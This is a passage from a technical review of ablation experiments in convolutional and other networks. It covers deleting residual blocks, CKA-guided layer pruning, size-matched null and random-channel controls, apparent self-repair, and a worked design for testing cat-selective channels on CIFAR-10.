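A wider angle reduced the damage from ablation but hardly affected decoder accuracy. More overlap increased the damage and made the decoders less accurate. Two representations can therefore be decoded equally accurately and still differ in how well one kind of information survives when the other is removed.

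Geometry explains part of the first result. If each quantity has a single direction and the angle between them is θ, removing one direction leaves a fraction sin θ of the other's length. Half remains at 30°, and nothing is lost at 90°, as in the two-unit example, where the class and detail units are perpendicular. The experiment confirmed that this relation holds approximately in the activations of real networks, where each quantity can occupy more than one direction and the responses are noisy.

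Both studies intervened at or near the end of the network. Yadav added noise just before the classifier, and Cho and colleagues replaced the network's later layers with their own decoders. Neither experiment therefore tests whether several more convolutional layers would damp or amplify the change. Testing this would require making the same edits in an early layer and measuring how far each later layer's representation moves.

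## Removing whole layers

Deleting a whole layer removes much more of a network than silencing a few channels, yet some networks lose almost no accuracy. The outcome depends first on whether a skip connection carries the layer's input around it.

In a plain network such as VGG, three successive layers compute f₃(f₂(f₁(x))). Without the second layer, the third receives f₁(x) instead of f₂(f₁(x)). Even if the two outputs have the same number of channels, matching channel numbers do not represent the same features. For example, if channel 12 of the second layer detected corners, the third layer's weights for that channel were trained on corner detections but are now applied to whatever channel 12 of the first layer detects.

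A residual block computes y₂ = y₁ + f₂(y₁). Deleting the block is a zero ablation of f₂(y₁), which leaves y₂ = y₁. The next block still receives each channel in its usual position.

### Counting the paths

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, described the difference in terms of paths. Substituting each block's formula into the next gives, for three blocks,

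y₃ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) + f₃(y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)))

A path from y₀ to y₃ either enters or skips each block, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths. One skips every block, three pass through one block, three through two, and one through all three. Deleting the second block removes the four paths that pass through it. In general, a network of n blocks has 2ⁿ paths, and deleting one block leaves half of them, 2ⁿ⁻¹. A plain network has only one path, so deleting any layer breaks it.

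The output is a true sum of eight separate terms only if the blocks are linear:

y₃ = y₀ + f₁y₀ + f₂y₀ + f₃y₀ + f₂f₁y₀ + f₃f₁y₀ + f₃f₂y₀ + f₃f₂f₁y₀

The number of surviving paths is a poor measure of the damage from deleting a block, because half the paths need not contribute half the output. If each of three blocks added 0.1 times its input to that input, the output would be 1.1³ = 1.331 times y₀. Deleting one block would remove half the paths but leave 1.21 times y₀, a loss of only about 9%.

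### Deleting and reordering blocks

Veit and colleagues tested a 15-layer VGG and a 110-layer ResNet with 54 blocks, both trained on CIFAR-10. They gave every VGG layer 128 channels so that they could remove any layer, and they did not retrain either network after a deletion. Removing any one layer reduced the VGG's performance to chance, but removing a single block from the ResNet usually made no noticeable difference.

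The exceptions were the downsampling blocks, which shrink the feature maps between stages. Deleting one of these raised the error modestly, even though the projection that resizes the maps on the skip path stayed in place. Results were similar for a 200-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, but deleting a downsampling block had a larger effect.

Error rose smoothly as Veit and colleagues deleted more of the network's 54 blocks at random. It more than tripled, from about 6% in the intact network to around 20% with ten blocks gone, though they describe the loss up to that point as slight. With 20 gone, performance dropped severely.

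They also swapped randomly chosen pairs of blocks, leaving out the downsampling blocks and any pairs whose dimensions did not match. The error again rose smoothly with the amount of reordering, even though some blocks now received input from blocks that normally came after them.

To explain why the network tolerates several deletions, Veit and colleagues looked at the lengths of the paths. If d of n blocks are missing, the share of paths through exactly x blocks that survives is

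C(n − d, x) / C(n, x)

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x blocks from n. For 54 blocks, this gives:

| Blocks deleted | Paths through 5 blocks | Paths through 10 blocks | Paths through 17 blocks | All paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 81% | 69% | 50% |
| 10 | 34% | 10% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 9% | 0.5% | 0.005% | 0.0001% |

Short paths are the most likely to survive when layers are removed, and they also seem to matter most in training. Veit and colleagues measured the gradient that reached the input along individual paths and found that it shrank roughly exponentially with path length. After accounting for the number of paths of each length, they found that almost all of the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. They then trained a new network using only 23 randomly chosen blocks for each batch, which kept most paths that short.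 Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training.

### An ensemble or a series of refinements?

Veit and colleagues concluded that a ResNet behaves like an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged. An ensemble also gets worse gradually as it loses members. In this interpretation, the paths are largely independent even though they were trained together.

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, objected that this does not explain how a block can work when its input changes. They proposed that the first block of a stage makes a rough estimate of a set of features, and later blocks refine it. Deleting a later block then makes the estimate noisier without changing what each channel stands for. Formally, if a_k is a channel's value after block k and A is the value the stage is converging on,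 the average of a_k − A over images should be zero.

They checked this on 5,000 images in a ResNet-50. The average error was close to zero in the first three stages but not in the fourth, where the blocks underestimated the final values. In every stage, the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. This is weak evidence if the stage's last output is used in place of A, because even a random walk tends to get closer to its end point.

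Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave refinement a more precise meaning. For a small block output F(h),

loss(h + F(h)) ≈ loss(h) + F(h) · ∂loss/∂h

so a block reduces the loss when its output points against the gradient. The cosine between the two was negative for every block they measured, especially the later ones. This doesn't settle the matter, since a useful member of an ensemble would also push the loss down.

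Deleting any block from a residual network removes half the paths through it, so path counting alone predicts that early and late blocks matter equally. Jastrzębski and colleagues found large differences between blocks in two ResNets that had no convolution on the skip path between stages. The first few blocks changed the representation a great deal, in some cases adding an output twice as large as their input, and deleting them severely reduced performance. Deleting most later blocks had little effect. In a standard ResNet-110 and a wide ResNet, where convolutions on the skip path resize the feature maps, no single deletion was as damaging. Refinement explains this pattern if an early block or a convolution between stages must produce the first estimate, which later blocks then refine.

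If late blocks all perform the same kind of refinement, it should also be possible to reuse one. Jastrzębski and colleagues ran the last block of a trained ResNet-110 another 20 times, scaling down its output to keep the activations from exploding. Accuracy on borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%, but there were only about 51 such images, so the network classified only around five more correctly, and the loss on the test set increased.

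Sharing weights during training gave clearer results. A ResNet-110 that reused one set of weights from the fifth block of each stage onwards reached an error of 6.62% when each use had its own batch normalisation. A ResNet-38 with about as many weights reached 6.99%, and an ordinary ResNet-110 with three times as many weights reached 6.13%. Repeating a block therefore helps, but separate blocks learn something that a repeated block does not.

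A more direct test of independence is to ask whether one layer's output changes what a later layer adds. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured this in language models with

δ = g_j(h + g_i(h)) − g_j(h)

where g_i and g_j are what an earlier and a later layer add to the activations h. If the layers work independently, δ is zero. For neighbouring layers in seven trained models, its average size was 0.52 to 0.80 times that of the later layer's actual output, up from 0.30 to 0.43 at the earliest checkpoints. Subtracting δ from the activations also did more harm than subtracting a random vector of the same size.

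These models are transformers, so the figures may not carry over to a ResNet, but they do show that layers with skip connections can depend heavily on one another. Such dependence is consistent with refinement, in which each block corrects the estimate it receives, but not with an ensemble of independent paths. On the present evidence, refinement within stages better describes what the blocks do, and path counting mainly explains why the network still has a usable signal after a deletion.

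### Deletions inside the block structure

If late blocks only refine an estimate, a long run of them may contribute very little. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in their 2020 study of block structure, the long runs of layers whose representations are nearly identical as measured by CKA. They deleted residual blocks one after another, starting from the end of each stage, and kept the skip connections.

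In networks with block structure, accuracy stayed almost level as blocks were deleted from inside that structure, mainly in the middle stage, while networks without block structure had no such plateau. Among networks trained from different random initializations, the drop in accuracy seemed to depend on how large and distinct the block structure was.

Linear probes suggest how accuracy survives the deletion of a residual block. Nguyen and colleagues placed probes before and after each residual addition and concluded that skip connections play an important part in preserving the representation through the block structure. Deleting a residual block there removes the changes it makes to the representation but keeps what the skip connection carries.

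Network depth complicates the comparison because deleting one block removes a much smaller share of a stage in a deeper network. A 164-layer ResNet of this design has 27 blocks in each stage, while a 38-layer one has six. Comparing networks of equal depth with and without block structure would separate its effect from that of depth. The penalty on dominant components that Nguyen and colleagues introduced in 2022 could produce such pairs.

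### Layer pruning guided by CKA

The plateau suggested that similarity scores could identify layers to prune. Pons, Yamamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Layer Pruning Through Similarity Metric Perspective*, turned this into a procedure for ResNets:

1. Run a set of images through the network and record the representation R just before the classifier.
2. Delete one candidate block, without any fine-tuning, and record the new representation R_i at the same place.
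3. Score the block as 1 − CKA(R, R_i), restore it, and repeat for every other candidate.
4. Permanently remove the block with the lowest score, fine-tune the network, and start again.

The score measures displacement in the last hidden layer rather than the step across the deleted block, so it reflects whether later blocks damp or amplify the change. The procedure cannot remove the blocks between stages, because their inputs and outputs have different dimensions. It can remove at most k − 2 of the k blocks in a stage, or 21 of the 27 blocks in a ResNet-56.

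| Network and images | Blocks removed | Arithmetic operations saved | Change in accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 20 of 27 | 75% | +0.08 points |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 21 of 27 | 79% | −0.66 points |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 20 of 27 | 75% | −1.96 points |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 41 of 54 | 76% | +0.23 points |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 47 of 54 | 88% | −0.41 points |
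| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 7 of 16 | 45% | −0.90 points |

All of these accuracies were measured after fine-tuning, so they do not show how much the deletions alone reduce accuracy. Experiments by Veit and colleagues, who did not retrain, give a rough idea. Their 110-layer ResNet had an error of about 20% after losing ten randomly chosen blocks, whereas Pons and colleagues removed 41 blocks from a network of the same depth with no loss of accuracy. Careful selection by Pons and colleagues may explain part of the gap, but fine-tuning after every deletion probably explains much of it.

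Retraining can make even a plain network work again after layers are removed. In *SGLP*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2024) removed layers from a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, cutting its operations by 60%, and retrained it to 93.48% accuracy. The VGG in 2016 therefore collapsed because its layers could not work with unfamiliar input, not because every layer was indispensable.

Li and colleagues instead used CKA to compare the layers of the intact network with one another. For each layer, they added up its similarities to every layer, including itself. They then divided the network into segments within which these totals varied as little as possible. They chose which layers to keep in each segment using a second score, based on the size of the gradients.

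The totals can miss a boundary. Suppose layers 1 and 2 have a CKA of 1, as do layers 3 and 4, and every other pair has a CKA of 0.2. All four totals are then 2.4, so they don't show the large change between layers 2 and 3. In a ResNet-56, changing the number of segments had little effect on the pruned network's accuracy. Li and colleagues interpret this as stability, but it could also mean that the segmentation contributes little.

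In *Pruning Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Nascimento, Pons and colleagues (2025) produced two candidates at each round, one with layers removed and one with filters removed. They fine-tuned both for ten epochs and kept the one whose representation had the higher CKA with that of the network before the round. For a more revealing comparison, they repeated the whole procedure but chose between the candidates at random. The table shows how much computation each version saved before its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below the original network's.

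| Network | Choice by CKA | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | 62.0% | 55.8% |
| ResNet-44 | 71.3% | 69.7% |
| ResNet-56 | 72.7% | 69.6% |

CKA did better each time, but most of the saving did not depend on it. On the ResNet-32, three other similarity measures saved 56.2%, 52.5% and 47.8%, and the last two did worse than chance. A separate criterion had already selected which layers or filters to remove, so the experiment tests only the choice between layers and filters.

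Without the ten epochs of fine-tuning, CKA favoured removing layers. Nascimento and colleagues attribute this to changes in the size of the weights. After fine-tuning, however, the score reflects both how much the deletion disturbed a candidate and how well the candidate recovered.

The procedure by Pons and colleagues also must run the network once for every candidate block. With labelled images, the same runs would give the drop in accuracy directly. A score based on the steps in the intact network needs only one run, so it would save far more work if it were reliable.

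### Does a small step mean a removable layer?

In principle, the length of a block's step does not determine how much deleting the block affects classification. Suppose a layer has one detail unit with a variance of 100, and a residual block adds an uncorrelated class unit with a variance of 1. The CKA between the block's input and output is 100/√(100² + 1²) = 0.99995, a step of only 0.01 radians, yet deleting the block removes the class unit. A block that doubled the detail unit in the cat and dog example would produce a step of 0.54 radians, but deleting it would change no labels if the classifier used only the class unit.

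In practice, blocks that change the representation more are often harder to remove. Jastrzębski and colleagues found that the early blocks they could not delete were also the ones that changed the representation most, but they compared the curves without calculating a correlation. Blocks are harder to rank where the representation changes little from one to the next. Sciandra and colleagues found that CKA between successive layers is often uniformly high, so the ranking may depend on very small differences.

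Larger comparisons come from transformers. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) examines models that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from images, and compares how much each span of layers changes its input with the damage from deleting that span. Cosine similarity and CCA both gave correlations above 0.90. CKA was not always the best guide to a single deletion, but it generally did best when the researchers could delete up to two spans.

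The choice of measure matters more in *ReplaceMe* (2025), which replaces deleted transformer layers with a linear map. *ReplaceMe* tested the removal of every run of eight consecutive layers from a Llama 3 language model. Accuracy was highest when the removed run had the lowest cosine distance across it, but removing runs with a small Euclidean distance often gave poor accuracy, possibly because Euclidean distance depends on the size of the activations. A layer can completely change the direction of small activations without moving them far.

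A measure that works in one family of models can fail in another. Kim and Lim removed two, three or four consecutive layers from seven language models and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. In six models, higher CKA went with less damage, with rank correlations between −0.44 and −0.81. In the seventh, Amber-7B, the correlations were +0.18, +0.01 and −0.07. Removing the two layers with the highest CKA raised its perplexity from 11.0 to 55.7, while removing the two with the lowest raised it only to 26.9.

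Kim and Lim suggest that a layer can be weakly linked to each neighbour and still take part in a computation that needs three or more layers, and that no pairwise score can detect this. A layer may also contribute a lot on its own, regardless of its links to other layers.

Similarity measured after a deletion can also mislead. *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) reports that models pruned by 50% answered multiple-choice questions no better than chance, although their remaining layers still had high CKA with the deep layers of the original models. A high score can help to shortlist layers for removal, but only testing the shortened network before any fine-tuning shows whether the original network was using them.

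## Controls that an ablation comparison needs

Accuracy can fall after an ablation because the network needed what the removed part computed, or because the ablation shifted the layer's activations. In a sensitive layer, any shift of that size can cause errors. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) reports an experiment in which adding noise to a single layer of a convolutional network reduced accuracy more in the lower layers than in the upper ones. An early channel can therefore look more important than a late one simply because it is early.

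### The size-matched null, step by step

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, pair each ablation with a control disturbance of the same size at the same place:

1. Record the layer's activations x and work out the shift that the ablation causes. For mean ablation this is Δ = x̄ − x, where x̄ holds the channel averages.
2. Shuffle the channels of Δ, using the same new order for every image and position. The shift keeps its length but no longer matches what each channel computed.
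3. Add the shuffled shift to the original activations at the same point and let the network finish.
4. Subtract the accuracy under the real ablation from the accuracy under this null, averaged over several shuffles. The result is the content effect, C.

If C is positive, losing the content did more damage than an arbitrary shift of the same size. In the example with two cats and two dogs, mean ablation sets layer 1's detail unit to 1 for every image. With two channels, the only possible shuffle moves the shift to the class unit.

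| Image | Intact (class, detail) | Detail unit ablated | Null |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat outdoors | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Cat indoors | 2, 0 | 2, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Dog outdoors | 0, 2 | 0, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Dog indoors | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Layer 2 doubles the class unit, and the network outputs "cat" if the result is above 2. The ablation changes no labels, so accuracy stays at 100%. Under the null, the outdoor cat scores only 2 and is labelled a dog, which lowers accuracy to 75%. C is therefore 75 − 100 = −25 points. When the class unit is ablated instead, accuracy falls to 50%, while the null changes no labels, so C is 100 − 50 = +50 points.

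The ablation of the detail unit and its null both move every image by exactly 1, but layer 1's angular CKA displacement is 0.79 radians for the ablation and 0.64 for the null. A comparison of representations should report both displacements at the ablated layer before those at later layers.

Kousar and Zia also tried reversing the sign of the shift in about half the channels, chosen at random. This keeps large shifts out of channels that normally vary little, but it is a weaker control because the other channels still shift exactly as in the real ablation. Resample ablation typically produces a shift about √2 times as large as that of mean ablation, so it is not matched for size.

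### Real and null damage in MambaVision

MambaVision is a family of image classifiers whose first two stages are convolutional. The last two combine attention with Mamba mixers, which process an image's patches in sequence and keep a running summary. Kousar and Zia ablated only the attention and Mamba mixers, so none of their results come from a convolutional layer. They used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and ten shuffles per block.

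In the smallest model, MambaVision-T, the most damaging ablation lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, and its null lowered it by 1.29. Averaged over 12 blocks, C was −0.016 points (90% interval −0.044 to +0.016). To check that the test could detect content, the researchers also ran it on two transformers, DeiT-Small and Swin-T. All figures below are in percentage points, except the content share.

| Model | Mean damage per ablation | Most by which the ablation was worse | Most by which the null was worse | Content share |
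|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 4.2 | 8.7 | 0.91 |

The test clearly detects content in the two transformers, but the null can do too much damage. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the ablation caused a drop of 1.4 points and the null a drop of 10.1. The null's larger drop may have occurred because shuffling put large shifts into channels where values are normally small.

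MambaVision's content effects are small partly because its ablations do little damage. The content share accounts for this by dividing the typical content effect by the typical damage, after a correction for noise. By this measure MambaVision is comparable to Swin-T, and both are far below DeiT-Small. The safest conclusion is that removing one MambaVision block does little harm, and that most of the harm depends on where the block is. Shifts of about the same relative size did 0.58 points of damage at one block and 0.08 at another.

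A single shuffle can give a misleading result. For Swin-T's first block, one shuffle gave a content effect of +1.65 points, but the average over ten shuffles was +0.32.

### What carries over to convolutional networks

The procedure needs only a layer with channels, so it could be applied to a VGG or a ResNet, though the numbers may be quite different. In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) added random noise to the input of single layers in a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10. The noise was 10% as large as the input, and its relative size shrank rapidly in the layers above.

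For a linear layer M, this happens because noise spreads over all directions, while the signal tends to lie along the ones that M amplifies. Suppose M multiplies one of 100 directions by 10 and leaves the others unchanged. A signal along the amplified direction becomes ten times larger, but noise spread evenly over all 100 directions grows only by a factor of √(199/100) = 1.41. Noise that was 10% of the signal's size before the layer is therefore 1.4% of it afterward.

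A shuffled shift probably resembles noise more than the real shift, so in a VGG it may fade where the real one persists. If so, C would be large partly because later layers amplify the directions in which activations usually vary. Kousar and Zia acknowledge that C includes this sensitivity. One remedy would be to take the shift from another image and rescale it to the right length, which keeps it within the usual directions but gives it the wrong content.

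The null also depends on whether the network has skip connections, so a null measured in a VGG can't substitute for one measured in a ResNet. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) reports that residual networks of 20 and 32 layers were more stable to noise than plain ones in all but two layers.

A shuffled shift added after ReLU can produce negative activations that never normally occur, like the −1 in the example. Adding the shift before ReLU avoids this, but ReLU then changes the shift's size. In a ResNet, a better place to add it is the output of a residual block just before the skip connection is added, because that output can be negative anyway.

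### Removing several parts together

Ablating parts one at a time can badly understate what they contribute as a group. In MambaVision-T, the drops from ablating each of the six attention mixers separately added up to 2.96 points, but removing all six at once caused a drop of 20.58 points, 6.96 times as much. Across the three model sizes and both kinds of mixer, this ratio ranged from 3.67 to 8.44.

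Some of this would happen with any set of disturbances. Two shifts of length 1 add up to a shift of length 2 if they point the same way, but only 1.41 if they are at right angles. Shuffling each block separately destroys any alignment between the shifts, so Kousar and Zia also used one shuffle for all the blocks in a stage. With these aligned nulls, the combined effect was 1.39 to 2.52 times the sum of the single effects, well below the real ratios.

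The evidence is weaker for pairs of blocks. Aligned nulls reproduced most of the extra damage in the four pairs with the strongest interactions, and only one pair did significantly more damage than its null. The Mamba mixers come before the attention mixers in every stage, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of mixer type from the effect of depth.

Most studies that jointly remove units from convolutional networks have not included such nulls. For example, Meyes and colleagues found excess damage from removing some pairs of units in a small MNIST network, but this could reflect either shared content or two aligned shifts.

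### Random sets of channels

A second kind of control removes other channels instead of shuffling the shift. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* used it to test channels that respond to optical illusions. It measured the difference in activation between two regions of an image that have the same colour but look different to people. Zeroing 140 selected channels reduced this difference in a later layer by 43.8%, while zeroing a random set of 140 channels reduced it by 4.7% on average across 500 sets (p = 0.008).

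The researchers had selected and tested the channels on the same 35 images. When they left the test image out of the selection, the median reduction was 21.8%. This is within the range that covers 95% of the random sets (−21.4% to 28.2%), although a median over images and a mean are not strictly comparable. The p-value therefore overstates the evidence that these channels are special.

Where to measure also matters. One layer further on, zeroing the illusion-sensitive channels changed the final image 9–14% less than zeroing random channels.

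In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) compared targeted and random channel ablation in ordinary convolutional classifiers. For each image, they repeatedly zeroed whichever channel lowered the probability of the predicted class most, until that probability had halved. They then revealed the image gradually, starting with the pixels that an explanation method ranked highest, and averaged the network's confidence along the way. For most explanation methods, this average fell to between 36% and 46% of its original value in VGG16 and ResNet50. When they removed the same number of channels at random, it stayed at about 99.5%.

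This contrast is large, but the researchers picked the channels because removing them did damage, and those channels may also have been much more active than the random ones. Removing the same number of channels does not ensure that the activations shift by the same amount. To address this in language models, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) adds random features to the control set until removing them takes away about as much activation as removing the targeted set. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) removes individual weights and draws its control weights from the same matrices and the same ten bands of magnitude as the targeted weights.

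The random ablation also has to be in the same part of the network as the targeted one. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), results for random sets of six layers varied widely because some sets included critical early layers. For a convolutional network, the simplest way to match location is to draw the random channels from the same layer as the chosen ones.

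The number of random sets limits how strong the evidence can be. If k of B random sets do at least as much damage as the chosen one, then

p = (k + 1)/(B + 1)

so 19 sets can never give a p-value below 0.05. With 320 sets, as in *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), the minimum is 1/321. That paper also found that a few random sets did far more damage than the rest, so the whole distribution is worth reporting. *Frivolous Units* (2019) drew three random sets and kept the one that allowed the most units to be removed, which overstates how many units a typical set could lose.

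Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, used separate data to choose which parts of the language model GPT-2 to ablate and to measure the resulting damage. The study recorded the log-probability of the right answer as well as accuracy. Accuracy can hide a loss of confidence when it is near 100%, and it cannot fall further when it is at zero. Huang also found that a common piece of code for removing one attention head removed a mixture of heads. Its results were almost uncorrelated with those of the corrected version (r = 0.06).

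### Apparent self-repair

An ablation sometimes does less damage than the removed part's contribution would suggest. Researchers call this self-repair because later parts seem to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures it by comparing the drop in the output score with the part's direct effect, which is what the part adds to that score without passing through later parts. If the direct effect is 0.5 but removing the part lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. If the score falls by 0.7, later parts have added to the damage, which the paper calls downstream breakage.

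Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that later parts do not start compensating after an ablation. Some of them oppose the earlier part all along, and removing that part also removes the signal they were opposing. To test this, the researchers varied the strength of the intervention. They used pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed only in the fact asserted. If a unit has activation a on one statement and a′ on the other, setting it to v gives a dose of

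λ = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a)

where m is the midpoint of a and a′. A dose of +1 leaves the unit as it was, 0 removes the difference between the statements, and −1 gives the unit its value for the opposite statement. With activations of 3 and 1, setting the unit to 0 is a dose of −2. With 3 and 2, it is a dose of −5. Zero ablation can therefore overshoot, by an amount that differs from one pair to the next.

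Within the range from −1 to +1, a later unit's contribution to the right answer was roughly a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Suppose own is 0.5 and γ is −1. The later unit then contributes −0.5 in the intact network and +0.5 at a dose of 0. An experimenter who saw only these two values might conclude that the unit had changed its behavior to compensate for the damage, although the same rule produced both values. Of 81 later units and directions that the intervention could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses fairly well.

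The evidence comes mainly from one true-or-false task in four language models, and the researchers selected units whose weights were linked to words for truth or falsity. Many smooth responses would also look like a straight line over a limited range. The explanation is plausible but not established for networks in general.

Redundancy can also make a channel look dispensable in one test and decisive in another, without any opposition. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves this for a simplified model. Suppose two channels each add −1 to the "cat" score for a dog photograph and +3 for a cat photograph, and the network answers "cat" if the total is above zero. For the dog photograph, removing either channel leaves a total of −1, so the answer stays "dog" without any repair. Replacing either channel's value with its value from the cat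 photograph raises the total to +2 and changes the answer to "cat".

Convolutional networks need a different measure of compensation. In a VGG, which has no skip connections, only channels in the last layer affect the output directly. A researcher can still vary the strength of the ablation by moving a channel part of the way towards its mean, and measure how far the activations in each later layer move.

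### A worked design

Suppose the question is whether the channels most selective for cats in one middle layer affect how later layers arrange the images. The following design would test this on CIFAR-10:

1. Train five ResNet-56s and five VGG-16s from different random starts, leaving out 5,000 of the training images. Use those 5,000 to choose the most cat-selective 10% of the layer's channels and to compute their means. Make every measurement below on the same 10,000 test images.
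2. Move the chosen channels 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the way to their means. Check that no other channel in that layer changes, and that undoing the intervention restores the original outputs exactly.
3. Match the full ablation with ten shuffled shifts, ten rescaled shifts from other images, and 199 random sets of channels from the same layer that have the same number of channels and about the same size of shift.
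4. Remove the chosen channels together with those most correlated with them. Compare the damage with the sum of the two separate effects, and with a null that uses one shuffle for both groups.
5. Record accuracy for each class, the log-probability of the right class, and the accuracy of new linear probes trained on each layer of the intact, ablated and null networks.
6. For each later layer, calculate the intact step, the displacement and the change in the step. Use two unlike measures, debiased angular CKA and the share of ten nearest neighbours that changes, and report a shuffled-image baseline for both.

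The change in the step should also be compared with a null. If the step is 0.30 radians in the intact network, 0.38 after the ablation and 0.36 on average under the nulls, then the ablation has lengthened it by 0.08 radians. Only 0.02 of that increase depends on what the channels computed.

The ten shuffles measure how much the null varies within one network, but not how much the result varies between training runs. Five separately trained networks are a bare minimum for each design, because all five would agree in sign once in 16 times even if the content effect were equally likely to be positive or negative.

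A nonsignificant difference between ablation and null does not prove that they are equal. Kousar and Zia set a margin of 0.10 points after a pilot run but before the main runs. They treated the average effect as equivalent to zero only if its 90% interval lay entirely within that margin. A new study would need its own margin for accuracy and for each similarity measure.

| Possible conclusion | Result that would count against it |
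|---|---|
| Accuracy fell because of what the channels computed | The nulls and matched random sets lower accuracy as much |
| The ablation changed how a later layer rearranges the images | The step changes as much under the nulls, or only one similarity measure shows a change |
| Later layers amplify the loss of these channels in particular | Null shifts grow by the same factor from the ablated layer onwards |
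| The ablation removed information about the classes | A new probe on the ablated layer is as accurate as before |
| The channels are unimportant | Removing them with their correlated channels costs much more than the two separate effects and the joint null |
| Later layers start compensating only after the damage | Their response is already proportional to the dose at 25% |
| The result holds for this design of network | The content effect changes sign between training runs |
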